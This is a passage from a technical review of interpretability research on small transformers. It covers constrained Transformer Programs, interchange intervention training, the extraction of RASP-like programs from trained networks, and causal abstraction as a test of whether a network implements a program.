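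Redundancy also seems to lower the number of effective features. *Dropout* switches off random neurons during training, which encourages a network to keep the same information in several places. Bereska and colleagues found that dropout reduced this number by up to half in small networks that compute parities. They suggest that the copies take up space that other features could have used. A neuron that responds to several features is therefore not proof of superposition, since spreading one feature over several neurons can produce the same appearance.

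### Effective features while a network learns to add

The measure is more reliable when it follows one network through training, because the settings stay the same. Bereska and colleagues did this for (*a* + *b*) mod 53. Their network, which was not a transformer, gave each number a 12-dimensional vector, combined the two vectors in a layer of 48 hidden units, and trained on 40% of the pairs. A compiled lookup table would need 53² = 2,809 hidden units, and even one that stored only the training pairs would need more than 1,100.

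The number of effective features dropped sharply when the network began to get new pairs right. The local learning coefficient, the complexity estimate Urdshals and Urdshals used for sorting, fell more smoothly over the same period, and the two measures were strongly correlated (*r* = 0.908). Bereska and colleagues suggest that the network first memorised its training pairs using many features in superposition, then reorganised them into a compact rule.

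The drop fits that account, but weight decay may instead only have cleared away noise around frequencies that the network already favoured, as in He and colleagues' experiment. That would lower the number of effective features even if the network never had anything like a lookup table. The drop was measured with only one random seed, and the count alone cannot show whether the network changed algorithms or cleaned up one that was already forming. A Fourier transform of the hidden units just before the drop could show which happened.

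## Networks trained under constraints to keep a program's structure

Lindner and colleagues compressed compiled models by freezing the program and letting gradient descent change only how the model stored its variables. Other researchers instead restrict a transformer to program-like variables and operations, then use gradient descent to find the program. In a further variant, they supply the program and train an ordinary transformer to follow it. These studies test whether gradient descent can reach program-like solutions when training requires them. The 2021 experiments with attention targets had tested this only for attention patterns.

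### A transformer that converts to code

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, designed a restricted transformer that a script can always turn into Python code. They call the trained result a Transformer Program. Its parts resemble the blocks that Tracr uses:

- The residual stream holds named variables, mostly one-hot, each with its own dimensions. A layer appends new variables and never overwrites old ones.
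- A *categorical head* reads one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value. Its matching rule pairs each query value with exactly one key value. The head copies from the nearest matching position, or from the first token if nothing matches.
- A *numerical head* adds up the matches instead of copying, so it can count. It is in effect a ready-made `selector_width`.
- Each feed-forward block is a lookup table with two input variables.

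A final classifier scores each possible answer by adding up contributions from all the variables. Its weights are real numbers, so this step is not discrete.

Gradient descent makes small adjustments, but a choice such as which variable a head reads is all or nothing. Friedman and colleagues therefore give each option a score and, during training, turn the scores into weights instead of picking one option. They add random noise to the scores, divide by a number called the temperature, and apply softmax. If two variables have scores of 2 and 1, then without noise their weights are 58% and 42% at a temperature of 3. At a temperature of 0.01, the first variable gets practically all the weight. Training lowers the temperature from 3 to 0.01 over 250 epochs. The script then keeps only the top option for each choice and writes out the code.

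### Results on short lists

Friedman and colleagues trained these networks on the tasks Weiss and colleagues had used, limiting sequence length and vocabulary size to 8 for reversal, histograms and sorting. For each task they tried several model sizes, each with five random starts, and kept the best model.

| Task | Layers and heads per layer | RASP program | Accuracy per token | Lines of code after pruning |
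|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 3 and 8 | 2 and 1 | 99.79% | 713 |
| Histogram | 1 and 4 | 1 and 1 | 100% | 160 |
| Sorting | 3 and 8 | 2 and 1 | 99.83% | 635 |

So gradient descent can produce discrete programs that are nearly always right, at least at this very small scale. The published sorting program has a length limit of 8, including special markers, so it sorts lists of at most six numbers, each from a set of five. There are 19,530 such lists, and the 16,000 training examples that Friedman and colleagues describe would be more than 80% of them.

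The histogram program matches RASP best, but the architecture provides the counting through a numerical head, so training only has to find the rule that each token matches identical tokens. When Friedman and colleagues removed all numerical variables, the best accuracy on histograms fell to 83.2%. Sorting was unaffected, at 99.99%, and its best model then had only two heads per layer, so sorting does not require eight.

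To see how a learned sorter works, Friedman and colleagues read the code of a smaller model with two layers and four heads per layer. The code was about 300 lines long, excluding the classifier weights, and sorted with more than 99% accuracy. One head attends to a 1 from positions near the start of the list and to a 4 from later positions. Finding a 1 raises the score of the answer 1 at the first two positions, and finding a 4 raises the score of 4 at the next four. They describe the program as a variety of such heuristics, some sensible and some brittle, whereas the RASP program uses a single counting rule.

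Part of this difference comes from the constraints. With the selector `smaller`, a 3 can select both 1s and 2s, but in these networks each query value can match only one key value. Friedman and colleagues also tried matching rules without this limit, and found that accuracy was similar but the programs were harder to understand.

A hand-written sorter for this architecture also differs from the RASP program. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) built one with three layers and a numerical head for every symbol. It uses the bucket sort that Weiss and colleagues inferred in their one-layer networks. The learned sorting model's extra layer and heads therefore do not by themselves show that training was wasteful.

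### A short program that training misses

The constraints allow a program that reverses a sequence using two layers with one head each. The first head copies the position of the end marker, the feed-forward layer subtracts each token's position from the marker's position, and the second head copies the token at the resulting position. Yet when Friedman and colleagues raised both the sequence length and the vocabulary size to 16, two-layer models that started from random weights got only about 24% of tokens right.

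To find the obstacle, they initialized most of the network to this solution and chosen parts randomly. The random parts always included the classifier and the internal weights of the feed-forward layer.

| Part that also started at random | Accuracy in three runs |
|---|---|
| None | 99.9%, 99.9%, 80.8% |
| Which variables the feed-forward layer reads | 95.1%, 94.1%, 95.3% |
| First head's matching rule | 99.1%, 83.9%, 78.2% |
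| Which variables the first head reads | 35.5%, 44.1%, 41.8% |
| Second head's matching rule | 37.9%, 40.3%, 18.5% |
| Which variables the second head reads | 17.1%, 13.7%, 20.2% |
| All of these | 23.2%, 23.6%, 24.1% |

The network could learn the subtraction without help but usually could not learn the attention. One run did recover the first head's matching rule and reached 99.1%, so Friedman and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they conclude that leaving any single part of the attention random prevents the network from learning the solution.

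The failure reflects a weakness in the softened search more than in the program. Weiss and colleagues trained ordinary transformers of this size to reverse much longer sequences, and the second layer learned the program's attention pattern. Friedman and colleagues found that standard transformers did better than the constrained ones on most tasks, by more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting. Forcing discrete choices can therefore prevent training from finding a solution, even when ordinary training finds something close to it.

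### Errors that test scores miss

A network with discrete variables and a small input domain can be tested on every possible input, which is rarely feasible for other networks. Lee and colleagues trained 2,160 Transformer Programs on nine tasks, then looked for failures in the best ones. The histogram and sorting programs they selected scored 100% on sampled tests, even when an output counted as correct only if every token was right, but both still failed on some inputs.

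Given seven copies of 4, the histogram program counted seven at every position but answered 6. No training example had required the answer 7, so the classifier had no label for it. Another network of the same size failed on 42 of the 335,922 possible inputs, all of which contained a symbol that occurred six or seven times. Lee and colleagues added examples with large counts and retrained five networks, and all five then answered every input correctly. At this scale, gradient descent can evidently learn a discrete histogram program that is correct on every input.

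A correct program can still compute its answer indirectly. In one of the retrained histogram networks, a head counts seven 4s, and a later operation adds up the counts at the seven matching positions to get 49. The classifier scores 7 above 6 only because of this sum, which has no corresponding variable in the RASP program.

Sorting was harder to repair. Five networks trained on ordinary random lists each failed on between 4 and 20 of the 19,530 inputs. After about 30 further training runs with different mixtures of examples, only one network had no failures. For a list of six 3s, the selected program returned 1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3. A sorter that moves tokens to their destinations could put them in the wrong order but couldn't output a number that was not in the list, so this error suggests that the program instead works as a classifier that adds up evidence for each answer.

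Networks also lose much of their accuracy as their choices become discrete. In one run on adding numbers of up to two digits, a softened network answered 90.5% of sums correctly, but the code extracted from the same checkpoint answered only 14.2% correctly. On the double histogram, all five networks in one experiment exceeded 99.8% accuracy while soft, but only one finished at 100%, and the worst finished at 32%. These networks had learned good solutions that relied on mixtures of variables, and the nearest discrete program often performed poorly.

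### Later architectures

Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025) tried to make the search easier in *Adaptive Transformer Programs*. They gradually replaced the softmax in the softened choices with a function that can give unlikely options a weight of exactly zero. Their categorical heads can blend one-to-one matching with graded scores, and their numerical heads also receive position information.

On the algorithmic tasks, their programs were 5% to 33% shorter than the Transformer Programs they trained for comparison. Accuracy rose from 99.74% to 99.99% on reversal, hardly changed on histograms, and fell from 99.98% to 99.86% on sorting. The largest gain was on the double histogram, from 66.8% to 91.8%, but that baseline was far below the 98.4% Friedman and colleagues had reported. At length and vocabulary size 16, the new method still reached only 59% on reversal and 88% on sorting. Lee and colleagues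 implemented the three changes themselves and tested them on ranking tokens by frequency. Average accuracy was 65%, compared with 82% for ordinary Transformer Programs. Their training setup was not identical, so this does not refute the original result, but it makes the benefit uncertain.

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, replaced one-hot variables with plain numbers. In their Discrete Transformer, each head learns to copy one number from one position, and each small feed-forward block combines two numbers. After training, they tested whether each head always copies from a fixed distance back or picks the largest or smallest recent value, and searched for a formula that reproduces each feed-forward block's outputs. The extracted code was perfectly accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers. For the task of checking whether exactly one of the last two bits is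 1, the code simplified to *x* + *y* − 2*xy*.

The tasks Zhang and colleagues used are mostly short formulas, and they left out tasks whose rules their formula search could not express. None of the tasks is sorting, reversal or a histogram. They acknowledge that operations over a whole sequence may need more layers as the sequence gets longer, because each head copies only one value.

Even under these constraints, networks with spare capacity duplicated work. On the task of adding the last two numbers, two heads both copied the previous number, and the output weighted one at 1.00 and the other at 0.01. Zhang and colleagues found that a penalty on the output weights removed much of this redundancy.

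Changing which components a network could use also changed the algorithm it learned. To find the larger of two neighbouring numbers, the usual network computed *y* + ReLU(*x* − *y*) in a feed-forward block. A network without feed-forward blocks instead used attention to select the larger number and copy it. Both networks solved the task with readable primitives.

### Ordinary-looking weights that follow a compiled circuit

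*InterpBench* trains standard transformers with a loss that constrains them to follow known algorithms. This avoids the artificial weights of Tracr models, whose algorithms are also known. Of the 86 networks in the collection, 85 follow compiled Tracr programs and one follows a simplified circuit from GPT-2.

The method, *interchange intervention training*, assigns each head and feed-forward layer of the compiled model to a component of the new network. It applies the same interchange intervention to both and penalises any difference between their outputs. For example, the sorting program computes the destinations 2, 0, 1 for the list 3, 1, 2 and the destinations 0, 2, 1 for the list 1, 3, 2. If the second set of destinations replaces the first during the run on 3, 1, 2, the compiled model moves the 3 to the front and the 1 to the end, and returns 3, 2, 1. The new network is trained to give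 the same wrong answer when its matching component receives its value from the other list.

This leaves a loophole, because the training never intervenes on components without a counterpart in the program. They can take over part of the computation while the assigned components still pass the test. The strict version closes it by also swapping the outputs of unassigned components and penalising any change in the answer:

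```
loss = error on normal runs
     + error after swapping an assigned component
     + w · error after swapping an unassigned component
```

The weight *w* ranged from 0.4 to 10, depending on the task. Some unassigned components had large effects on the output in networks trained without the last term, and these effects were much smaller in networks trained with it. Unassigned components may still add a constant, and the penalty covers only inputs like those in training.

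The researchers trained the 16 main networks until they reached 100% on both kinds of intervention on held-out data. Because training continued until the scores were perfect, they show that gradient descent can find weights that pass these tests, but not how easily networks learn these programs. The position of the components mattered little, since the method assigned each compiled head to a randomly chosen head in the same layer.

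The researchers compared the output weights of the first feed-forward layer in compiled, strictly trained and naturally trained networks for the token-fraction program that Lindner and colleagues had compressed. Nearly all of the compiled network's weights were zero, while the strictly trained network's weights were distributed much more like the naturally trained network's. On 11 tasks, the researchers also removed the components that an automatic method had judged irrelevant, using a range of thresholds. The resulting changes in accuracy correlated more closely between strictly and naturally trained networks than between compiled and naturally trained ones.

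Of the five levels, these networks match the compiled model in algorithm, as far as whole components can represent it, but can differ in encoding and weights. Their weight histograms resemble those of naturally trained networks, but this does not show that the two kinds of network share an algorithm, because a histogram omits how the weights are arranged.

### From constrained to ordinary training

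These results show that gradient descent can arrive at a composition of primitives for small tasks, given strong enough constraints. This weakens one objection to explaining trained networks as such compositions. But the constraints also rule out other kinds of solution. Every Transformer Program converts to code, even when it performs poorly. In Lee and colleagues' main comparison, the best program for ranking tokens by frequency got only 16% of complete answers right. A Transformer Program is a composition of primitives by construction, as a compiled model is, so its structure is not evidence about networks trained without these constraints.

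A network composed of primitives can still be hard to understand. Lee and colleagues examined two frequency-ranking programs, each with 96 learned components and over 2,000 lines of code. They traced particular errors to how correct counts entered the final scores, but could not recover the full algorithm of either program.

*ALTA* directly compares constrained and ordinary training on the task of deciding whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of 1s. One program moves through the string one position per layer and flips a stored bit at every 1. Another counts all the 1s in a single layer and looks up whether the total is odd. The researchers trained feed-forward layers on each program's intermediate values, using strings of up to 20 bits, and compiled the remaining weights. Networks trained on the step-by-step program, in a version that uses relative positions, also handled strings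 of 21 to 40 bits. Those trained on the counting program failed whenever a string had more 1s than any in training, because their training had not covered the lookup for larger totals. Networks trained end to end, on inputs and answers alone, failed in the same way, although in theory a deep enough one could have learned the step-by-step program. That program has only 7 rules in its reduced form, against 31 for counting, but it needs many more layers. Ordinary training therefore seems to have favoured the shallower solution over the one with fewer rules, though this is inferred from the similar errors, and the researchers did not look for a count inside the networks.

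## Programs extracted from ordinary trained networks

Training a network under program-like constraints doesn't show whether ordinary training ever produces a short program. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) offer the best evidence that it sometimes does. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, they rewrite a transformer trained in the standard way as a very long program, then shorten the program while checking that it still gives the network's answers. Researchers tested earlier decompilers, such as the one in Thurnherr and Riesen's *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024), on weights compiled by Tracr, for which a short program was known to exist.

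### Length generalisation as a predictor

The study tests an idea about *length generalisation*, which means giving correct answers on inputs longer than any in the training data. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) conjectured that a transformer is likely to generalise this way under three conditions. A single transformer must be able to solve the task at every length. The solution must be short when written in RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP. The training data must be varied enough that no shorter program fits them but fails on other inputs.

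One example is counting up. Given 2 and 5, the network must output 2, 3, 4, 5. A short program outputs the first number, then keeps adding 1 to its latest output until it reaches the second number. No step depends on the length of the sequence, so a network that learned this program from short sequences would also handle long ones.

Zhou and colleagues present the conjecture as a prediction about behaviour, not as a claim that trained weights resemble compiled ones. A network could generalise for some other reason, so researchers still had to check what the successful networks compute.

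### From weights to a short program

The target language is D-RASP, a version of RASP that stays closer to real attention. Its `select` returns a score for each pair of positions instead of true or false. Its `aggregate` adds the scores from any number of selectors and applies softmax, so attention can be graded. A further operation, `project`, turns a variable into scores for the possible outputs. Programs start from two one-hot variables, `token` and `pos` (the position). The method has four steps:

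1. **Make layer normalisation linear.** Normalisation divides each vector by its own standard deviation, which no fixed matrix can do. Huang and colleagues replace the varying divisor with learned constants. If the network's answers change too much, the method fails here.
2. **Rewrite the network.** Each vector in the residual stream is now a sum of parts that arrived by different paths, and each part becomes a variable. In the first layer, queries and keys each have a token part and a position part, so a head's score splits into four selectors. The token–token selector is the same kind of table that Urdshals and Urdshals read from their sorting networks. Given linear normalisation, this rewriting is exact.
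3. **Prune.** Every connection gets a gate, and a closed gate passes on a learned constant in place of the real value. Gradient descent closes as many gates as it can while keeping the output probabilities close to the original ones.
4. **Substitute primitives.** The researchers try to replace each remaining table with one from a library, such as "same token" or "previous position". They do the same for feed-forward operations, for example with one that sets the largest entry to 1 and the rest to 0. If nothing in the library fits a table, they make the table sparser and push its entries towards whole numbers.

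The programs produced by the second step grow rapidly with the number of layers. A network with one layer of four heads becomes 56 lines, but one with four such layers becomes 16,201,616. Each layer keeps every variable and adds a version from each of the four heads, making five, and the feed-forward layer then adds a transformed version of each, making ten. The two starting variables therefore become 20, 200, 2,000 and finally 20,000. Each head also needs a selector for every pair of variables, which comes to 4 × 2,000², or 16 million, in the last layer alone. To avoid writing all this out, the researchers prune whole components first, then paths, then pairs of queries and keys.

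They repeat the pruning with different penalties on size and keep the shortest program that matches the network on at least 90% of inputs. An input counts as a match only if the program and the network agree at every output position. Matching the network differs from being correct, since a faithful program must also reproduce the network's mistakes.

### Which networks yielded programs

Huang and colleagues trained small transformers in the style of GPT-2 on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150. They counted a network as generalising if it got at least 90% of the inputs with 101 to 150 tokens completely right. On eight of the eleven algorithmic tasks, at least one network generalised, and the method extracted a program for all eight. It extracted none for the other three, which were parity, binary addition and copying strings with many repeats. The appendix lists several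 networks for some tasks, including these:

| Task | Layers and heads per layer | Accuracy up to 50 | 51 to 100 | 101 to 150 | Program extracted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent token | 4 and 4 | 100% | 100% | 99.7% | yes |
| Sorting | 1 and 1 | 97.8% | 100% | 100% | yes |
| Counting up, lower learning rate | 1 and 4 | 100% | 100% | 94.8% | yes |
| Counting up, higher learning rate | 1 and 4 | 100% | 24.0% | 0% | no |
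| Copying distinct tokens | 2 and 1 | 100% | 100% | 99.1% | yes |
| Copying distinct tokens | 4 and 4 | 100% | 8.3% | 0% | no |
| Copying distinct tokens backwards | 2 and 1 | 100% | 100% | 99.2% | yes |
| Copying distinct tokens backwards | 2 and 4 | 100% | 40.7% | 0% | no |
| Parity | 4 and 4 | 93.9% | 67.5% | 63.2% | no |
| Binary addition | 4 and 2 | 50.0% | 1.1% | 0% | no |

The most informative rows are the pairs of networks trained on the same task. The two networks that count up have the same architecture and are both perfectly accurate at the training lengths, but a program could be extracted only from the one that generalises. The addition network provides little evidence because it had not learned even the short sums.

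The pattern was weaker on formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. The network had to output, at each position, which symbols could come next. Networks generalised on 14 of the 17 languages, and the method extracted programs for nine of the 14. Three of those nine programs are correct but hardly compositions, because they contain no attention. For strings made up only of 1s, the program is a constant, and for the other two languages the current symbol alone determines what may follow.

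A better example is the language of balanced brackets nested at most four deep, with "a" opening and "b" closing. The extracted program attends equally to every token so far, which gives the shares of a's, b's and the BOS marker. The marker occurs once, so its share is that of a single token. After "aab" the shares are 2/4, 1/4 and 1/4. The a's exceed the b's by 1/4, or one token, so one bracket is open. The feed-forward step then allows another "a" if fewer than four brackets are open, a "b" if any are open, and the end of the string if none are. Like the counting circuits for histograms, this program uses the marker to recover a count from an average.

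### The most frequent token, and copying

To find the most frequent letter, the extracted program needs three lines, which in lighter notation are:

```
shares     = aggregate(no selector, token)
scores     = project(shares, same token)
prediction = softmax(scores)
```

With no selector, the head attends evenly to every token. For the letters "obro" between a BOS marker and a separator, "o" has a share of 2/6, and "b" and "r" have 1/6 each. The second line gives each letter a score proportional to its share and excludes the markers, so "o" scores highest. This is the kind of inventory Behrens and colleagues described, except that the network doesn't have to turn the shares into counts. The programs from two networks, one 16,201,616 lines long and the other 56, both reduced to these three lines.

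The same program was extracted from networks trained to decide whether a string has more 0s or more 1s. In the informal 2026 experiments on that task, however, 0s attended mostly to 0s and 1s to 1s. The two findings may be compatible, because pruning substitutes uniform attention wherever doing so hardly changes the answers. The extracted program therefore shows that uniform attention is sufficient, but not that the original head attended uniformly.

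The program copies a string of distinct tokens in two attention steps. The first stores the preceding token at each position. The second finds the position whose stored token equals the current one and outputs that position's own token. Suppose the string is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the network has just output 23. The position containing 6 has stored 23, so the network outputs 6. This two-step pattern, called an *induction head*, also occurs in large language models.

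The copying result is especially strong evidence for an explanation built from primitives, because library entries replaced every operation in the program and Zhou and colleagues had proposed the same mechanism for this task before anyone extracted it. By contrast, researchers added rotation to the candidate primitives after seeing it in the networks they wanted to explain.

### Sorting 10, 15, 4, 9

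The sorting network has one layer and one head. It receives a list of distinct numbers followed by a separator, then outputs the sorted list one number at a time. The extracted program is:

```
s1         = select(q=token, k=token, op=table)
a1         = aggregate(s1, token)
new_a1     = element_wise_op(a1)
prediction = softmax(project(new_a1))
```

The table in the first line contains an attention score for every pair of numbers. Scores are highest for keys just above the query and fall off for larger ones. The separator's row favours small numbers. For the list 10, 15, 4, 9, the program runs as follows:

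| Current token | Numbers in the list above it | Gets the most attention | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| separator | – | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 9, 10, 15 | 9 | 9 |
| 9 | 10, 15 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 15 | none | no single number | end of sequence |

Attention isn't perfectly sharp, so at the 4 the head returns mostly 9, with some 10 and 15. The feed-forward step in the third line picks out the largest entry. At the 15, all the scores are similar, so the head returns a diffuse mix, which the same step turns into the end marker.

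For this list, the RASP sorter counts one number smaller than 9 and sends the 9 to position 1. The extracted program instead selects the smallest number above the current one at each step, as Urdshals and Urdshals had already concluded from their networks' weights. It doesn't count smaller numbers or compute destinations, and it doesn't keep the running totals used by the one-layer counting sort.

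As with those networks, part of the difference comes from the task, which requires the network to output one number at a time. The result therefore doesn't show that a network trained to produce the whole list in parallel would avoid the RASP algorithm.

It shows that a network can fail to match RASP and still have a short description in a richer language, in this case one with graded scores.

Gatmiry and colleagues found that sorting with one attention layer failed on longer lists, yet this network sorted lists of up to 150 numbers. The difference may come from the training data, because lists of up to 50 numbers from a vocabulary of about 150 already contain many small gaps, whereas Gatmiry and colleagues mostly used lists of 16. Long lists are also a weaker test here than they seem, since a list of more than 100 numbers out of 150 has an average gap below 1.5. All of the network's errors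 were on lists of up to 50, where gaps can be wide.

### Copying backwards

Reversal gives a similar contrast. The program that Huang and colleagues extracted from a two-layer network uses neither the length of the input nor the opposite index, on which the RASP program relies. For the string 14, 23, 6, 9, its first layer stores the preceding token at each position:

| Position holding | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | separator |
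|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored token | BOS marker | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 |

At the separator, the second layer attends to the separator itself and retrieves the 9. At the newly output 9, it attends to other occurrences of 9 and retrieves the 6 stored at the original 9. This continues until the layer retrieves the BOS marker at the 14, and the output table converts that marker into the end marker.

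Once the network has output 9 and then 6, the token before the new 6 is a 9, and a head that stored that 9 would confuse the next step. After the separator, the first layer therefore stores only the separator. The output table converts the stored separator, too, into a score for the end marker, so it does not favour a wrong number. Four selectors control what the first layer stores, and only one of the program's tables matched a library entry. A four-layer network yielded a similar algorithm, with an extra feed-forward step that sharpens the result.

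This method works only if the tokens are distinct, since a repeated token would have two predecessors. Weiss and colleagues trained their reversal networks on random strings and had them produce all outputs at once. Those networks attended to the opposite position, as the RASP program does. The format and the data may therefore explain much of the departure from the RASP program here too.

### Other seeds and earlier checkpoints

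For each of the eight tasks, Huang and colleagues trained ten networks that differed only in their random seed.

| Task | Networks that generalised | Networks that yielded a program | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent token | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Majority of 0s and 1s | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Copying, no repeated pairs | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Copying backwards | 8 | 9 | 4 |
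| Copying distinct tokens | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Counting up | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three interleaved majorities | 0 | 2 | 2 |

All ten networks trained on sorting kept the same connections after pruning, and their tables had an average correlation of 0.96. On backward copying, the tables of networks with the same connections had a correlation of only 0.67.

These runs also show that length generalisation is a good but imperfect predictor of whether the method can extract a short program. On interleaved majorities, the method extracted programs from two networks that had not generalised, and on copying without repeated pairs it failed on three that had. At least six of the 80 networks are exceptions to the link between generalisation and extraction, which held for every algorithmic network chosen for the main comparison.

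Extraction usually failed on networks that were still learning. After 1,400 training steps, one network copied 99.9% of strings with up to 50 distinct tokens and 81.0% of those with 101 to 150, but the method found no adequate program. The method did extract the induction-head program from the finished network, which copied 99.1% of the longest strings.

A network trained to copy strings without repeated pairs yielded two programs at different times. Single tokens can repeat in this task, so the network has to find the earlier place where the last two tokens occurred together. At step 3,300, one selector matched the current token, another matched the token before it, and the head added their scores. Only the right position met both conditions, so it got the highest total. (This addition of scores is what prevents Tracr from compiling an "either–or" selector, but it suits a "both–and" condition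 perfectly.)

In the finished network, a feed-forward layer instead combined three neighbouring tokens into one variable, with a separate value for each possible triple, and a single selector compared the triples. Accuracy on the longest strings was 99.8% at step 3,300 and 99.7% at the end. If both extracted programs are faithful, the network changed its algorithm with almost no change in its outputs.

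### How much a 90% match establishes

The 90% match threshold is stricter for tasks with longer outputs. If errors were independent, a 90% match on lists of 100 numbers would mean agreement on about 99.9% of individual tokens. Finding the most frequent token produces only one output, so the threshold requires just 90% agreement on that task, although the extracted programs reached 99% and 100%.

Some programs lost accuracy when the researchers simplified their tables. The sorting program matched its network on 95% of inputs after pruning and 90% after simplification. One of the two programs for counting up fell from 94% to 86%, and one for interleaved majorities fell from 92% to 80%, so neither meets the 90% criterion as printed. Each of these two tasks has a second program that does, so the count of eight tasks doesn't change.

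A close match between a program's outputs and the network's also means less when the network is nearly perfect, because any correct program will then agree with it. For example, the RASP sorter, adapted to this format, would match the sorting network's outputs better than the extracted program does. The case for the extracted program is that its selectors and tables derive from the network's weights.

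The last step weakens that connection somewhat. When no primitive fits a table, the researchers simplify the table by training further on the original task, which can move the program towards correct answers and away from what the network computes. On brackets nested up to twelve deep, the final steps raised the program's accuracy from 92% to 100% and its match with the network from 92% to 99%, so the program did not move away from the network in this case. Comparing the two on inputs that the network gets wrong would test this better.

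The failed checkpoint at step 1,400 suggests that the method does not simply produce a correct program whenever one exists. That network copied about 93% of strings correctly, averaged over the three length ranges, so a perfect copying program would have passed the 90% threshold, but the method did not find one.

Library primitives replaced 34% of `select` operations, 30% of `project` operations and 19% of feed-forward operations in the extracted programs. The rest are learned tables or functions that a person has to interpret. In the sorting program, neither the selector nor the feed-forward step matched a primitive. That program has only a few lines, but they include a table with more than 22,000 entries. The table's pattern is easy to describe, but the line count greatly understates the program's size. Any transformer with linear normalisation has some D-RASP program, so a program is informative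 about a particular network only if it is short and has readable parts.

### Networks that yielded no program

Huang and colleagues suggest that the extractions failed because the networks rely on entangled mechanisms or heuristics. That may often be right, since most of these networks needed a large share of their connections to keep a 90% match, even with ordinary layer normalisation left in place. But extraction can also fail because of the method's requirements.

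For the bracket languages, the method extracted counting programs at nesting depths of 2, 4 and 12 but not 3, although the depth-3 network was also 100% accurate at every length tested. Extraction failed at the first step because that network did not tolerate linear normalisation. It might still count brackets as the networks for the other depths do, but use normalisation to do so. Extraction also failed on a language that requires the network to remember whether the latest symbol other than 2 was a 0. This failure fits the theory better, because the task has no program in C-RASP, a counting-based dialect that theorists have linked to length generalisation. The network still scored 100%, but Huang and colleagues suspect that their test strings were too easy to expose its errors.

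The program must also match the network on long inputs, including those the network gets wrong. Six networks were nearly perfect up to 50 tokens but failed on longer inputs. When the researchers required a match only up to 50 tokens, linear normalisation and pruning succeeded on three of them. Those three may well run short programs within their training range. For the other three, the match stayed close to zero, so erratic behaviour on long inputs cannot fully explain why extraction failed.

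The way the networks were chosen also limits what the successes show about ordinary training. The researchers tried 108 combinations of layer count, head count, width, learning rate and dropout rate, and for each task they kept the network that generalised best. They then added a few others for comparison. With the settings chosen for counting up, only one of ten seeds generalised and yielded a program. The study therefore establishes that gradient descent can produce short programs without an explicit requirement to do so, but not how often it does so when networks aren't selected for length generalisation.

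## Formal tests of whether two networks run the same program

A mismatch between a trained network and a compiled model is evidence against explaining the network as a composition of primitives only if that explanation rules out the mismatch. For example, a sorting network that counts the smaller tokens could encode the count differently from the compiled model, but it must have some internal state that behaves like the count. Researchers can conclude that this state is missing only if their test would have detected it. They can check this by running the test on a compiled model or on a network trained to follow one.

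### Brackets and attention patterns

Attention patterns are a poor basis for judging whether two networks run the same program. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer, single-head transformers on strings with two kinds of bracket, nested at most four deep. A program would normally determine which closing bracket may come next by keeping a stack of the brackets still open. In a transformer, the corresponding pattern is for the second layer to attend to the most recent bracket still open. All the trained networks predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy, but most did not show this pattern.

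The attention patterns also differed between networks trained from different random starts. Wen and colleagues used 40 random starts and measured the squared difference between pairs of networks' attention patterns on a string of 16 brackets. The average was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, not far below the 2.85 for random patterns. When they restricted the first layer to passing on only each bracket's type and depth, the average fell to 0.24.

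Their theory explains why so many patterns work. A matched pair such as "()" has no effect on what may come next, so the contributions of its two brackets must cancel. Wen and colleagues prove that, for a two-layer network whose first layer has the same restriction to predict optimally at every length, its second layer must satisfy a *balance condition*. This condition requires the difference between the scores of an opening bracket and its partner to be the same for every closing bracket that attends to them. It is necessary if every token still contributes something after layer normalisation, and sufficient in a construction with linearly independent codes and a six-layer feed-forward block. For strings of a fixed length *N*, a network with a smooth feed-forward block and a nearly optimal loss must satisfy a weaker version, in which the relative influence of a matched pair shrinks in proportion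 to 1/*N*.

Uniform attention meets the balance condition because all its score differences are zero. Wen and colleagues forced networks to attend uniformly, and the networks still exceeded 99% accuracy. Huang and colleagues extracted a bracket-counting program from a network trained on a language with one kind of bracket, and that program also attends uniformly.

A single weight matrix can be just as uninformative. Wen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a large enough random transformer can be pruned to approximate either of two different transformers while any one chosen matrix is the same in both pruned versions.

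However, the trained networks did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length. Some of the variety may therefore come from different partial solutions rather than different ways of running a complete algorithm. Wen and colleagues say their results do not contradict work that analyses the whole circuit of a particular network.

### Causal abstraction

The most widely used formal test, based on the theory of causal abstraction, compares what happens when researchers change the internal states of the network and the program. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses the theory to unify many interpretability methods, including circuit analysis and activation patching. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) applies it to the older philosophical question of when a physical system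 implements a computation.

The theory treats both the network and the program as causal models, in which each variable is a function of earlier ones. A map τ translates the network's states into values of the program's variables. A second map ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the program. The program is an abstraction of the network if, for every allowed intervention *i*,

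```
τ(result of running the network under i) = result of running the program under ω(i)
```

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this equation does not specify where in the network each program variable is. A *constructive abstraction* does so by giving each program variable its own group of network variables and a map from the group's values to the program variable's values. The groups do not overlap, and some network variables may belong to none of them.

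A group of hidden units can represent a value that no single unit in the group represents alone. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, one hidden unit computes ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) and another computes ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁). The program variable "the inputs are equal" is true exactly when the two units have the same value.

Trained networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers apply a one-to-one *alignment map*, usually a rotation, to a layer's activations and look for each variable in a group of the new coordinates. Distributed alignment search finds this map by gradient descent. Its score, *interchange-intervention accuracy*, is the share of swaps after which the network's answer matches the program's.

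### Two encodings of one position variable

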